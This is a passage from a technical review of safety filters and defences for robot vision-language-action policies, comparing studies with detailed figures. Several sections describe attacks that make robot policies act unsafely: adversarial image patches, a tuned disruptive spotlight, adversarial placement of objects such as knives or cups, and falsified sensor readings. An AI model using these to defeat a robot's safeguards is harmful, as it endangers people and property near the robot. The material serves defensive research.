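### A cup of water and a laptop

Some safety rules that depend on what an object is can be turned into limits on motion. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a CBF filter that can stop a robot from carrying a cup of water above a laptop. Their software first makes a labeled 3D map from 50 to 200 depth images. GPT-4o then answers narrow questions about whether the robot may hold the cup above each object, whether the arm should approach the object more slowly, and whether the cup may tilt.

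If the cup must not go above the laptop, the software copies the laptop's measured points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets, forming a column over the laptop. A function g equals 1 on the column's surface and is larger outside, so h = g − 1 works like any other barrier. The usual quadratic program then keeps the cup out of the column. The software omits the column when the robot carries a dry sponge.

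The same filter can make the arm more cautious. In one demonstration, changing α(h) from h² to h²/4 cut the permitted rate of approach to a quarter. The rule against tilting is weaker because it is a penalty that the filter weighs against following the command.

People steered a real arm through these scenes, and some of their commands broke the constraints. The table shows the average share of time in violation.

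| Held object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but did almost nothing about a candle under balloons. This is good evidence that avoiding collisions and avoiding semantic hazards are different problems, even for the same arm on the same table.

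The zeros count only violations of the constraints that the software had produced. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. This is the safer kind of error, since an unnecessary detour usually matters less than a spill. However, the researchers seem to have adjusted the prompt on the same examples, so GPT-4o may do worse on new objects. They also tested only static scenes. If someone moved the laptop, the column would stay where it was until the software made a new map.

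This method could work for many hazards, because avoiding them means keeping one thing away from another. A similar column over the bucket of bleach could keep the ammonia away. But the model first has to identify the two as dangerous together, which is harder than working out the geometry.

### Filters that follow a written constraint

Brunke and colleagues had to define a shape for each of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" and "around". Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot with many skills may need guardrails that are "safety generalists". In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai tried to train one filter that could follow different written constraints.

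The filter uses π0.5's vision-language backbone to combine the camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle". A learned critic then estimates the reachability value of the proposed action under that constraint. If the value is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those the critic rates as safe, picks the one closest to the original.

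In a simulated task of moving a block, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%. Even with exact object positions from the simulator, the filter left a 46% collision rate in the block task, so poor vision was not the only problem.

The researchers then replaced the familiar obstacles with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. Each scene contained one object the robot had to avoid and one it could touch. The controller drove the arm toward each object in separate runs.

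| Task | Objects | Hit the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

With new objects in the block task, the filter hardly distinguished between the two. It did better at stacking, where the constraint named the next block to grasp. With three blocks in new colors, the robot kept to the right order in 82% of trials, about the same as with the original colors. With four blocks, new colors reduced the rate from 64% to 44%.

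These were all new examples of familiar kinds of constraint. The tests don't show whether a filter trained to avoid objects could follow a rule about keeping a cup upright, and Tabbara and colleagues say that broader filters will need to generalize across types of constraint. They don't claim that their filter is guaranteed to obey a constraint.

They also asked eleven vision-language models whether a picture showed a violation of a stated constraint. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the violations. A filter that relied on this model would miss nearly half the violations, even with the rule in its prompt. Later models may do better.

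### Soft judgements and hard limits

Researchers who favor actuator-side protection object that a model's judgement sets no hard limit on what the robot does. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to SafeVLA, since the trained robot's behavior still depends on a model's probabilistic outputs. If a checker misses 2.3% of dangerous plans, 23 out of every 1,000 get through. The checker does nothing to limit how hard the arm then moves, whereas a force limit still works in all 23 cases.

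This is a good reason to keep a force limit even when a robot has a constitution, but not to ignore context, because a force limit doesn't prevent the robot from mixing bleach and ammonia. A physical barrier sometimes can, and locking the ammonia in a cupboard is more dependable than relying on a model to account for the danger. But an owner can do this only for hazards that somebody has foreseen.

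A model's judgement can safely add to physical limits if it can tighten them but never loosen them. The filter from Brunke and colleagues puts semantic constraints and collision constraints in the same quadratic program. A wrong answer from GPT-4o can cause a detour or fail to prevent a spill, but it can't switch off collision avoidance.

Blocking actions doesn't help when the harm comes from doing nothing. In one ASIMOV example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. A filter could keep the robot in the room, but the policy still has to turn off the stove. This is the best argument for training the policy to act safely, as SafeVLA does, even though such training doesn't guarantee safety.

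Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a framework that combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards. The company compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because each has gaps, but together they help prevent accidents. In one example, its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model identifies the risk of a shock in a video of a child near an electrical outlet and estimates the last moment when someone could intervene.

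The models can also detect a person entering the robot's working area, and should then stop the robot. But Google DeepMind states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes users responsible for operating the models safely. By the logic of the German insurers' guide, which doesn't count limits that aren't safety functions, a factory would still need a separate safety-rated way to protect that person.

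## Does either protection hold when the other fails?

An engineer who adds a motion limit in case the camera fails has to check that the limit doesn't also depend on the camera. The table sorts the actuator-side protections by the information each one needs about the robot's surroundings.

| What the limit must know | Examples | How bad perception can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the robot | Limits on joint position, speed, force and energy | It can't, as long as the joint sensors work |
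| Distance to the nearest surface or person | Laser-scanner stops, FEARL's rules, the barrier for a whole room | The sensor misses something or places it too far away |
| Positions of particular objects | AEGIS and the filters built on it | The software can also pick the wrong object or get its size wrong |
| What the objects are | RoboGuard, the filter that keeps water away from laptops | A model can also mislabel an object or overlook a danger |

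Limits further down the table depend more on perception, but they can also prevent a wider range of harm. For example, a robot that obeys the force limit for a person's chest can still knock over a cup. Tipping a 300 g cup that is 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall takes a push of about 1.2 N at the rim, which is less than a hundredth of that limit.

If only the policy fails, all four kinds of limit should keep working. Agarwal has some evidence for this. To make π0.5 run faster on a laptop, the researchers trimmed its input and halved its flow-matching steps. With the filter on, collisions with a moving hazard rose only from 22.4% to 22.9%, and collisions with static hazards rose by 1.75 percentage points. These changes would disrupt the policy much less than an adversarial patch, but the result is consistent with the limits working when the policy fails. The harder case is when the filter's own information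 is wrong.

### Where the remaining collisions come from

The theorem behind AEGIS rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle, but only if the software picks the right object and makes the ellipsoids large enough. It also assumes the gripper starts clear of the obstacle. AEGIS still had collisions in more than a fifth of its test episodes.

Hu and colleagues blame the failures on perception and modeling, not the control method. The vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object, or the detector draws its box in the wrong place. The software can also discard too many depth points, which makes the ellipsoid too small and could leave out a moka pot's handle. Unguarded parts of the arm can also hit things.

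Agarwal's experiments help check this explanation because in some runs the simulator gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision in static scenes.

| Parts of the arm guarded | Obstacle located from images | Exact obstacle data |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Perfect information lowered the collision rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, and guarding more of the arm lowered it by 6 to 8. With both, the arm still collided in one episode out of seven. Imperfect perception therefore accounts for a large share of the collisions, but less than half in either row.

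Some of the rest probably involve the unguarded elbow and upper arm, or moments when the filter found no safe command. The filter also only approximates how the controller will move the forearm. The scoring is also strict, since an episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimeter, even if another object nudged it. In the tests with moving hazards, the robot touched the hazard in only 48% of the filtered episodes that counted as collisions.

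A serious perception error can also go unnoticed in an average. In 6 of 624 episodes, the naming model gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object, leaving the real hazard unguarded. The overall collision rate was 22.44%, the same as when the researchers supplied corrected names.

The attention-based filter depends more closely on the policy, because it uses the policy's attention to decide which object is the target. Park and colleagues recorded that attention in 80 multi-step episodes without letting the filter use it. Attention on the target early in an episode predicted whether the policy would succeed, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This makes attention a useful warning signal, as they say, but it also suggests that the filter's information gets worse when the policy is about to fail.

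### A bottle that is 3 cm closer than it looks

A measurement error can make a control barrier function filter allow too high a speed. In the earlier gripper and bottle example, the filter limits the approach speed to 10h m/s, where h is the gap in meters. If the true gap is 5 cm but the depth camera places the bottle 3 cm too far away, the filter calculates a gap of 8 cm and allows 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s.

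About a tenth of a second later, the measured gap is 3 cm and the gripper is touching the bottle. The filter still allows 0.3 m/s toward it. Every command has satisfied the condition, and the measured h has stayed positive throughout.

The speed at contact is the error multiplied by the factor of 10, here 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 m/s. At that speed, the 12 kg arm from the earlier collision calculations would be within the limit for hitting a person's chest that can recoil (0.58 m/s) but above the limit for hitting a forearm pinned against a table (0.23 m/s). A separate speed cap of 0.23 m/s would still work, since it doesn't use the camera.

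The filter can allow for the error if the engineer knows how large it can get. Let ĥ be the measured gap, and suppose it never exceeds the true gap h by more than ε. Then ĥ − ε ≤ h. Writing k for the factor of 10, the filter limits the approach speed v to

v ≤ k(ĥ − ε)

Since ĥ − ε is at most h, the speed is also at most kh, the limit perfect measurements would give. The original proof therefore applies to the true gap, even if the error changes over time. In the example, a measured gap of 8 cm now allows 10 × (0.08 − 0.03) = 0.5 m/s, the limit for a true gap of 5 cm. At a measured gap of 3 cm the gripper has to stop, and below that it has to back away.

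The 3 cm margin reduces the space the gripper can use. If the measurement is correct, the gripper stops 3 cm from the bottle unnecessarily. If the bottle looks 3 cm closer than it is, the gripper stops 6 cm away. For a bottle 7 cm wide, the forbidden circle on the table grows from 38 to 133 square centimeters, not counting the size of the gripper. To pass between two bottles, the gripper needs a measured gap 6 cm wider than itself. It can't pick up anything right beside a bottle, and if the tabletop has the same margin, it can't pick up a fork lying on it.

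An error of 3 cm is realistic. In Agarwal's static tests, the median error in the center of the fitted ellipsoid was 2.1 cm, and for a moving hazard the error was about 5 cm. The median is not an upper bound, since half of the errors were larger.

Small errors did less damage in practice than the bottle example suggests. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid by 2.5 cm, the filter still achieved 92% of its original reduction in collisions compared with no filter. A 5 cm shift left 73%. Ellipsoids usually enclose some empty space around an object, which probably acts as an unintended safety margin. But moving the hazard 5 cm away while the ellipsoid stayed in place left only 28%.

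The calculation also shows how perception research can improve actuator-side protection. For each centimeter of error that better perception reliably removes, the robot can work a centimeter closer to obstacles with the same guarantee.

### Filters designed for bad measurements

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this margin to systems more complicated than a gripper moving toward a bottle. If x̂ is the estimated state and its error is at most ε, the filter requires

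∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The new term is the margin. L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how sharply the natural drift of h, the allowance α(h) and the effect of a command on h, respectively, can change with the state. In the bottle example, only the allowance depends on the position, so L₂ is 10, the others are zero, and the condition becomes v ≤ 10(ĥ − ε), as before. When L₃ is not zero, stronger commands need a larger margin because their effect on h is less certain.

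Dean and colleagues prove that a controller that obeys this condition, and doesn't change its commands too abruptly, keeps the true state in the safe set. They assume that the error has a known bound and that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. A blocked camera violates the second assumption, because the bottle could be in many hidden places and the picture would be the same.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary CBF filter let the machine leave its safe set, while the new filter kept it inside. The same thing happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that run, the machine stayed safe with the new filter, but the largest error was 0.201, so the filter's assumed bound of 0.2 was slightly too small even in the researchers'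 own simulation.

If ε is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues therefore calculate the largest tolerable error for each state and turn it into a requirement for training data. In their simplified model, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving that part requires four times as many examples. The perception team can use this requirement to decide where to collect more images. But the proof depends on the worst-case error, while machine-learning researchers usually study average error.

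Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate a new bound for every image. They assume that an attacker can change all the pixels but each one only by a small amount, and that the engineer knows how wrong the position estimate can be on a clean image. Verification software then works out a set S that contains every state the robot could be in. The filter allows a command u only if

min over s in S and d in D of V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0

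V is the reachability value from the section on shields, f gives the next state, and D contains the possible outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The command must be safe for every state in S and every disturbance in D. If it isn't, the filter chooses the command whose worst case is best.

Rober and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if it has a single control input and S isn't too large. Near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control has to help in every state the system might be in. If a picture could mean that an aircraft is at either the left or the right edge of a runway, no rudder command is safe in both cases.

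The main test of GUARDIAN was a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway 20 meters wide. When its images were disturbed, the aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN, including in all 100,000 simulated variations of the run. On a simpler one-dimensional system, the filter from Dean and colleagues was more cautious than GUARDIAN. When the possible sensor noise doubled, that filter could no longer find a command that met its condition, but GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

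A robot arm would be much harder. The aircraft's network saw images of 8 by 16 pixels, and its motion had three state variables, compared with 14 for a seven-joint arm. The assumption about the attacker is also wrong for an adversarial patch, which changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so the engineer would need a different kind of bound to cover it.

False sensor data can disable an ordinary safety filter. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) protect drones from this, provided that only a limited number of sensors are wrong. Those sensors can be wrong by any amount. The software combines recent measurements with the drone's past commands and finds every state that fits this data when that number of sensors is ignored. The filter then looks for a command that is safe in all of those states. The proof assumes such a command always exists, which is hard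 to verify. When the filter couldn't find one, the software made the drone hover.

The test drone had two measurements of each position and speed in the horizontal plane, eight in total, and the researchers falsified one of them. They used a different kind of false data in each of four tests. The drone had to stay inside a square 6 meters wide. With an ordinary filter, it flew out in three of the tests. The secure filter brought it back inside and kept it there in all four. However, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, so the tests left out the ordinary disagreements between independent sensors.

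*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from part of the same group, explains how much redundancy a robot needs. If s sensors may be false, software can always recover the true state only if the remaining sensors would still be enough after removing any 2s of them. When each sensor measures a distance directly, the robot therefore needs three sensors to withstand one false reading. With two, the filter can detect that they disagree but not which one is right, so it has to keep the robot safe under both readings. If one camera shows a bottle 5 cm to the left of the gripper and another shows it 5 cm to the right, the gripper has to move slowly in both directions.

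These results show that a filter can tolerate bad perception when its designers can bound the error or the number of faulty sensors. But the Segway, the aircraft and the drone were all vehicles with a few state variables and a fixed boundary. A VLA arm has to keep locating new objects, and nobody has a reliable worst-case bound on the error in those locations. Agarwal lists bounds on perception error as a future improvement, so the filter in that paper does not yet include a margin for it.

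### When the camera works and the arm still hits something

The opposite test removes the limits on motion without attacking the images. In SafeLIBERO, the unfiltered policies that Hu and colleagues tested collided in more than 80% of episodes. Agarwal's rerun of π0.5 gave a collision rate of 83%, and the results from Park and colleagues for the static scenes average 82%. The median collision in Agarwal's replays moved the obstacle by almost 15 cm.

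Hardening the policy against patches could hardly have changed these results. The hardened policy is trained to copy the original's responses to clean images, so if the original hits the milk carton, a perfectly hardened copy will hit it too. At best, this defense can bring a robot under attack back to a collision rate of about 80%.

Some robustness training could even make a robot less safe. If developers treat an extra object on the table as a disturbance and train the policy to move as if it weren't there, the arm may hit the object. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects hardly reduced the task success of several models. Those models may be robust, but a policy that ignores obstacles and pushes them aside would produce the same result.

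Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *RedVLA*. They added one ordinary object, such as a cup or a knife, to a LIBERO scene, but did not edit the instruction or the camera images. The robot could still do its task safely. They then moved the object up to ten times, looking for a position where the policy would do something unsafe, such as knocking the object over or picking up the knife.

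Averaged over ten kinds of scenario, the share of runs with the unsafe behavior ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. In most of these runs, the robot still completed its task or at least interacted with the right objects, so the policy had not broken down. More capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA-OFT completes many more of the ordinary tasks than OpenVLA, but the unsafe behavior occurred in 90.5% of its runs. This may be because a policy that often fails early never reaches the dangerous object.

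These are worst-case figures, since the researchers searched for bad positions. Before the adjustments, their initial placements caused unsafe behavior in 39 to 57% of single trials, depending on the model. The researchers had chosen even those placements because the arm was likely to go there. The figures therefore don't predict how often a robot would behave unsafely in someone's kitchen, but they do show that a cup in the wrong place is enough to cause an accident.

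The problem also appeared on physical Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. On three simple tasks, such as putting a pear on a bowl, the robots normally succeeded more than 90% of the time. With a knife on the target or cups along the arm's path, they grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only 10 trials, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

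Supporters of perception-side defenses have a partial answer in one group of RedVLA scenarios, where all six models failed every task because they went for the added object instead of the right one. Better object recognition might prevent that mistake. Hardening against patches doesn't train that skill, but broader perception research could.

In many other cases, the policy may already have had the information it needed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small monitor called SimpleVLA-Guard to predict danger from π0's internal activity and stop the arm. It reduced unsafe behavior from 90.9% to 31.4% of runs on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. The monitor learned from RedVLA's scenarios, so it may do worse with other hazards. Still, it could only have worked if π0's internal activity contained signs of danger that π0 failed to act on.

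Training on collision-free demonstrations, as in LIBERO-Safety, can teach a policy to act on what it sees. But it changes how the policy moves, and it hardly counts as a defense of perception.

A limit on what the robot can do still works when the policy's vision fails, as long as the limit has its own accurate information. Even with well-defended vision, a policy can run the robot into a clearly visible obstacle.

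### An experiment with both protections

Most of this evidence comes from studies that tested one protection at a time, on different robots and tasks. A direct comparison would test one robot in four versions: unprotected, with a hardened policy, with limits on its motion, and with both. Each version would face the same scenes, including an obstacle seen in clean images, a moved camera, a printed patch, and a new patch designed to attack the complete system.

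The researchers would have to separate the limits as the first table does, because a speed cap and a camera-based filter could react very differently to a patch, and averaging their results would hide the difference. They would also have to protect the filter's own perception. AEGIS finds obstacles with a separate detector, so hardening the VLA's visual encoder would leave that detector unprotected, even in the version with "both" protections.

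Task success and harm need separate scores, since a robot can fail its task harmlessly or finish it and still do damage. Testers could measure harm by having the robot work near dummies that record force and pressure, and by using cameras to measure how far it pushes other objects.

The definition of a collision can change the result considerably. In Agarwal's tests with moving hazards, the filter reduced collisions by 58% when any small movement of the hazard counted as a collision, and by 76% when only contact between the robot and the hazard did.

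The experiment would be large but feasible. Detecting a drop in collisions from 30% to 20% by the usual statistical standards would take about 290 trials of each version in each condition. With four versions and four conditions, that makes about 4,600 trials, a little over twice as many as Yin and Zhang ran on their physical arm. Testing the speed cap and the filter separately would require more trials, but the researchers could run most of them in simulation and repeat the most informative ones on hardware.

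No published study appears to have tested whether either protection holds when the other fails. Agarwal comes closest, with controlled tests of how well a VLA filter works when obstacles are misplaced or moving, but those tests include neither an attack on the images nor a hardened policy. The main studies of patch defenses for VLAs measure task success and don't add a collision filter. GUARDIAN combines verified perception with a safety filter, but for a simulated aircraft. OpenVLA-OFT would be a practical model to start with, because researchers have already hardened it against patches and measured how often the original version collides in SafeLIBERO.

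## What does each protection cost the robot's task?

Engineers usually expect a safety measure to lower performance. A speed cap slows every movement, a safety margin puts part of the table out of reach, and a filter replaces actions that the policy selected to complete the task. FEARL's shield, for example, prevented every rule violation in simulation but cut the SmolVLA version's task success by 12 percentage points.

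AEGIS instead raised task completion in its first tests. Hu and colleagues found that π0.5 completed 50.88% of SafeLIBERO's tasks on its own and 68.13% with this control barrier function (CBF) filter correcting its actions.

### When avoiding collisions helps

A collision doesn't end a SafeLIBERO episode, so a robot can hit an obstacle and still succeed. But it often fails afterwards, for example because the fallen obstacle hides the object it has to pick up.

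In one scenario, π0.5 had to put a milk carton in a basket while an obstacle stood close to the carton. It collided in all 50 episodes and never finished the task. With AEGIS, it finished in 74% of episodes. In a similar scenario with chocolate pudding, success rose from 6% to 92%, even though the arm still moved the obstacle in 68% of episodes. Making the collisions gentler may have been enough to let the robot finish. These two scenarios out of 32 account for nearly 30% of the total gain in success.

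A filter can raise task success only where collisions cause failures. It won't raise success on a clear table, where there is nothing to hit, and it adds little when the robot can knock over a cup and carry on, as it did in many RedVLA runs.

The 17-point gain also comes from tests that locked the gripper's orientation, which made the tasks harder for π0.5. When the gripper could rotate, success rose by only 10 points, from 57.8% to 67.5%. On the multi-step tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

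### How a correction can leave the policy lost

A policy learns what to do in the situations its demonstrations cover. When a filter changes an action, the arm ends up in a different position, and the next camera image is taken with the arm there. If the demonstrations don't include that position, the policy may act erratically or stall. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Hu and colleagues saw it when AEGIS pushed the arm higher than it usually was in the training data.

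Suppose a robot must carry a bowl to a plate, and a tall milk carton stands between them. In every demonstration, the gripper carried the bowl about 15 cm above the table, so the policy moves the gripper straight toward the plate at that height. Near the carton, the filter cuts the forward speed. The gripper meets the upper half of the ellipsoid around the carton, so each correction also pushes it slightly upward. A few seconds later, the gripper is 30 cm above the table and clear of the carton.

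The filter has prevented a collision, but the wrist camera now shows the plate from a height that no demonstration included. The policy might open the gripper too early and drop the bowl, or output tiny movements until the episode ends, at 15 seconds on most SafeLIBERO tasks. Either way, the episode counts as collision-free but the task counts as failed.

Filtering can reduce task success much more when obstacles move. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested policies that generate actions by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. In three simulated tasks, a ball moved around the table while the arm worked. Adding a CBF filter reduced the policies' success rate from an average of 91% to 4%.

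Their own filter changes only the arm's speed, not its path. It turns each action chunk into a path and checks up to 1,000 times a second that the arm can still stop safely. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the path it was already following. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

The success rate with this filter was 69% when it ruled out all contact and 72% when it allowed light contact. Another unsafe run, apparently with the same path software but no braking, averaged 70%, so the braking itself may have had almost no effect on the success rate. The 4% result comes from one CBF filter and three tasks, but it shows that the gain in SafeLIBERO doesn't always occur. Braking has a different weakness, which is that the arm waits indefinitely if a bottle stays in its path.

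### Demonstrations that prepare a policy for corrections

A robot that has to go around a bottle needs a policy that can continue from the other side. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues tried to produce such a policy with InteR-VLA, a method that changes the demonstrations.

They trained π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set, people took the direct route every time. In the "diverse" set, 150 of the 200 demonstrations followed other routes, such as curves to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way. In the "multi" set, an obstacle blocked the direct route in 150 of the 200 demonstrations, and people went over it or around either side.

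The researchers then put an obstacle on the direct route and ran each policy 20 times on a physical Franka arm, with a filter modeled on AEGIS. The table shows how often the robot finished the task.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Diverse, filter | Multi, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
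| Drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the ordinary policies collided in every run, even when they completed the task. When the filter was on, no policy collided. The filter stopped π0.5 from colliding but made it fail the task instead, and the varied demonstrations then restored its success rate. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish 65% from 75%, but the jump from 5% is far too large to be chance.

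Huang and colleagues also give a short mathematical argument. Let p_F describe the situations the robot meets with the filter on, p₀ those in the ordinary demonstrations, and p₁ those in the varied ones. The distance D between two distributions runs from 0, if they are identical, to 2, if they don't overlap. When a share β of the training data is varied, the distance from the whole mixture p_mix to p_F satisfies

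D(p_mix, p_F) ≤ (1 − β)D(p₀, p_F) + βD(p₁, p_F)

Suppose the distances on the right are 1.6 for the ordinary demonstrations and 0.8 for the varied ones. With 150 varied demonstrations out of 200, β is 0.75, and the mixture's distance is at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The varied data therefore helps if it is closer to p_F than the ordinary data. Nobody can check this in advance, because p_F depends on the filter, the policy and the room. Closer training data makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

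The benefit carried over to new conditions. When Huang and colleagues changed the size, type or position of the obstacle, both varied sets beat the ordinary one by at least 20 points. They also trained π0.5 on a mix of 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. It then closed the drawer in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary training alone.

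The demonstrations didn't replace the filter. Without it, the share of collision-free runs on the sponge task fell from 100% to 80% for the diverse set and 65% for the multi set. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50% and 35%, respectively. A company would have to record extra demonstrations, but it could keep a filter that works with other policies.

### Putting the barrier inside flow matching

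AEGIS corrects one action at a time, after the policy has finished a chunk of actions, so the policy can't adjust the rest of the chunk to fit the correction. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (July 2026) instead applies the correction during the ten steps in which π0.5 turns noise into actions.

After each step, the software adds up the chunk's ten planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each one. If B_j is the predicted gap to an obstacle after movement j, minus a 1 cm margin, the chunk must satisfy

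B_j ≥ 0.1 B_(j−1)

so a single movement may use up at most 90% of the remaining gap. If the chunk breaks this rule, the software finds the smallest correction that satisfies it, measured by the sum of squares. The next flow-matching step then starts from the corrected chunk.

Penalizing the square of each change spreads a correction over several movements. Suppose the gripper has to be 3 cm further left by its sixth movement. Making the whole shift in that movement gives a penalty of 3² = 9, while shifting 0.5 cm in each of the six gives 6 × 0.5² = 1.5. The arm therefore starts to turn early instead of swerving at the last moment.

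In SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the multi-step tasks, it completed 76.8%, while AEGIS completed 43.8%. Episodes took longer, averaging 300 time steps instead of 262.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the simulator supplied it with exact obstacle positions, while AEGIS had to find them in images. In Agarwal's tests, exact obstacle data alone cut collisions by 9 to 11 points, which is more than the difference in collision avoidance between the two methods here. The AEGIS figures also come from the tests with a locked gripper, where even the unfiltered π0.5 completed only 35.8% of the multi-step tasks instead of 54.3%. The idea is plausible, but these numbers don't show how much it contributes.

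An anonymous project page, *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, describes a similar method for π0 on a small physical arm. In more than 150 trials, the policy finished 75% of its tasks unfiltered, 68% with an external CBF filter, and 77% with the built-in barrier. If the trials were split roughly evenly, each figure could be off by about 12 points, so the three are hard to tell apart. The difference in safety was much clearer, as the built-in barrier prevented every violation while the unfiltered policy avoided violations in only 15% of trials.

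Correcting a path during generation can also leave it stuck against a barrier. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025), which predicts a path first and corrects it in a second phase, therefore reports how often such "local traps" occur.

### Keeping a way to finish

An action can be safe in itself and still lead to a place from which the policy can't finish. In October 2026, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, proposed choosing actions partly by the futures they leave open. In the simplest version of their theory, the best action a has the highest value of

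log π(a) + log Z(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and Z(a) is the chance that the policy will then finish the task safely. Suppose the policy gives moving forward a probability of 0.6 and turning left 0.3. If the chances of finishing safely afterwards are 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.06 and 0.15, so the robot should turn left.

Calculating Z exactly would take far too long, so the working system, VICS-G, uses clues from recent events instead. It intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. It then compares up to 13 candidate actions and picks one that seems safer and more promising.

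The researchers tested it on the simulated mobile robot from SafeVLA. The table shows task success, with the average safety cost per episode in brackets, for policies trained only for task success. The middle column gives results for a simpler method that checks only whether the next move is safe.

| Task | Policy alone | Next move only | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89.4% (1.7) | 77.5% (0.9) | 89.4% (1.6) |
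| Find an object | 78.0% (8.0) | 67.5% (0.9) | 75.5% (3.4) |
| Find and pick up | 48.8% (15.1) | 30.8% (3.0) | 51.2% (10.8) |

Checking only the next move gave the lowest safety cost, partly because the robot often gave up early. In one episode where the robot had to find an apple, the policy alone failed with a safety cost of 23. With only the next move checked, the robot stopped early with a cost of 3, while VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11. A low safety cost is less impressive if the robot didn't finish the task, although stopping early may still be the right choice when the hazard is severe.

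The evidence for Z, the theory's central quantity, is weaker than the evidence for the whole system. VICS-G's score includes a small term that stands in for Z. Adding this term lowered the average cost in only four of six test settings, and in one it raised the cost and cut success by 3 points. Another version simulated four possible futures for each of up to three actions. It finished without a violation in 30.2% of 172 episodes instead of 27.9%, a difference of four episodes. A physical robot would need an accurate simulation of its surroundings to do the same.

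### When robustness training removes color

Training a policy against disturbed images usually lowers its success on clean ones only slightly. Xu and colleagues' patch training lowered OpenVLA's average success without a patch from about 75% to 73%, and the copied defenses for OpenVLA-OFT lowered success by less than a point. But average success can change little even if the policy loses one skill.

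In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (July 2026) found that training SmolVLA to withstand a disruptive spotlight lowered its success without one. They searched for the spotlight color, brightness, height and beam width that would disrupt a policy most. Under this spotlight, SmolVLA failed every task in three LIBERO suites. They then trained it on images with randomly changed colors, brightness and sharpness, a standard remedy. On the suite that varies the arrangement of objects, success under the spotlight rose from zero to 78.8%. Without the spotlight, success fell slightly on that suite, from 81.2% to 79.4%, and more on a harder multi-step suite, from 58.4% to 50.2%.

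The training could turn a red ball any color while the correct action stayed the same, so the policy learned to ignore color. When the researchers removed all color from the images, the original policy's success on the first suite fell from 81.2% to zero. The trained policy scored 80.1%, about the same as with color. LIBERO tasks seldom require a robot to tell apart objects of the same shape, so the benchmark scores barely showed the harm from ignoring color.

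A physical arm then had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. Under ordinary light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the trained one in 48.8%, about what it would get by choosing a ball at random. In 90% of its failures, the trained policy grasped the wrong color. In a kitchen, it could make the same mistake with two bottles that differ only in the color of their labels.

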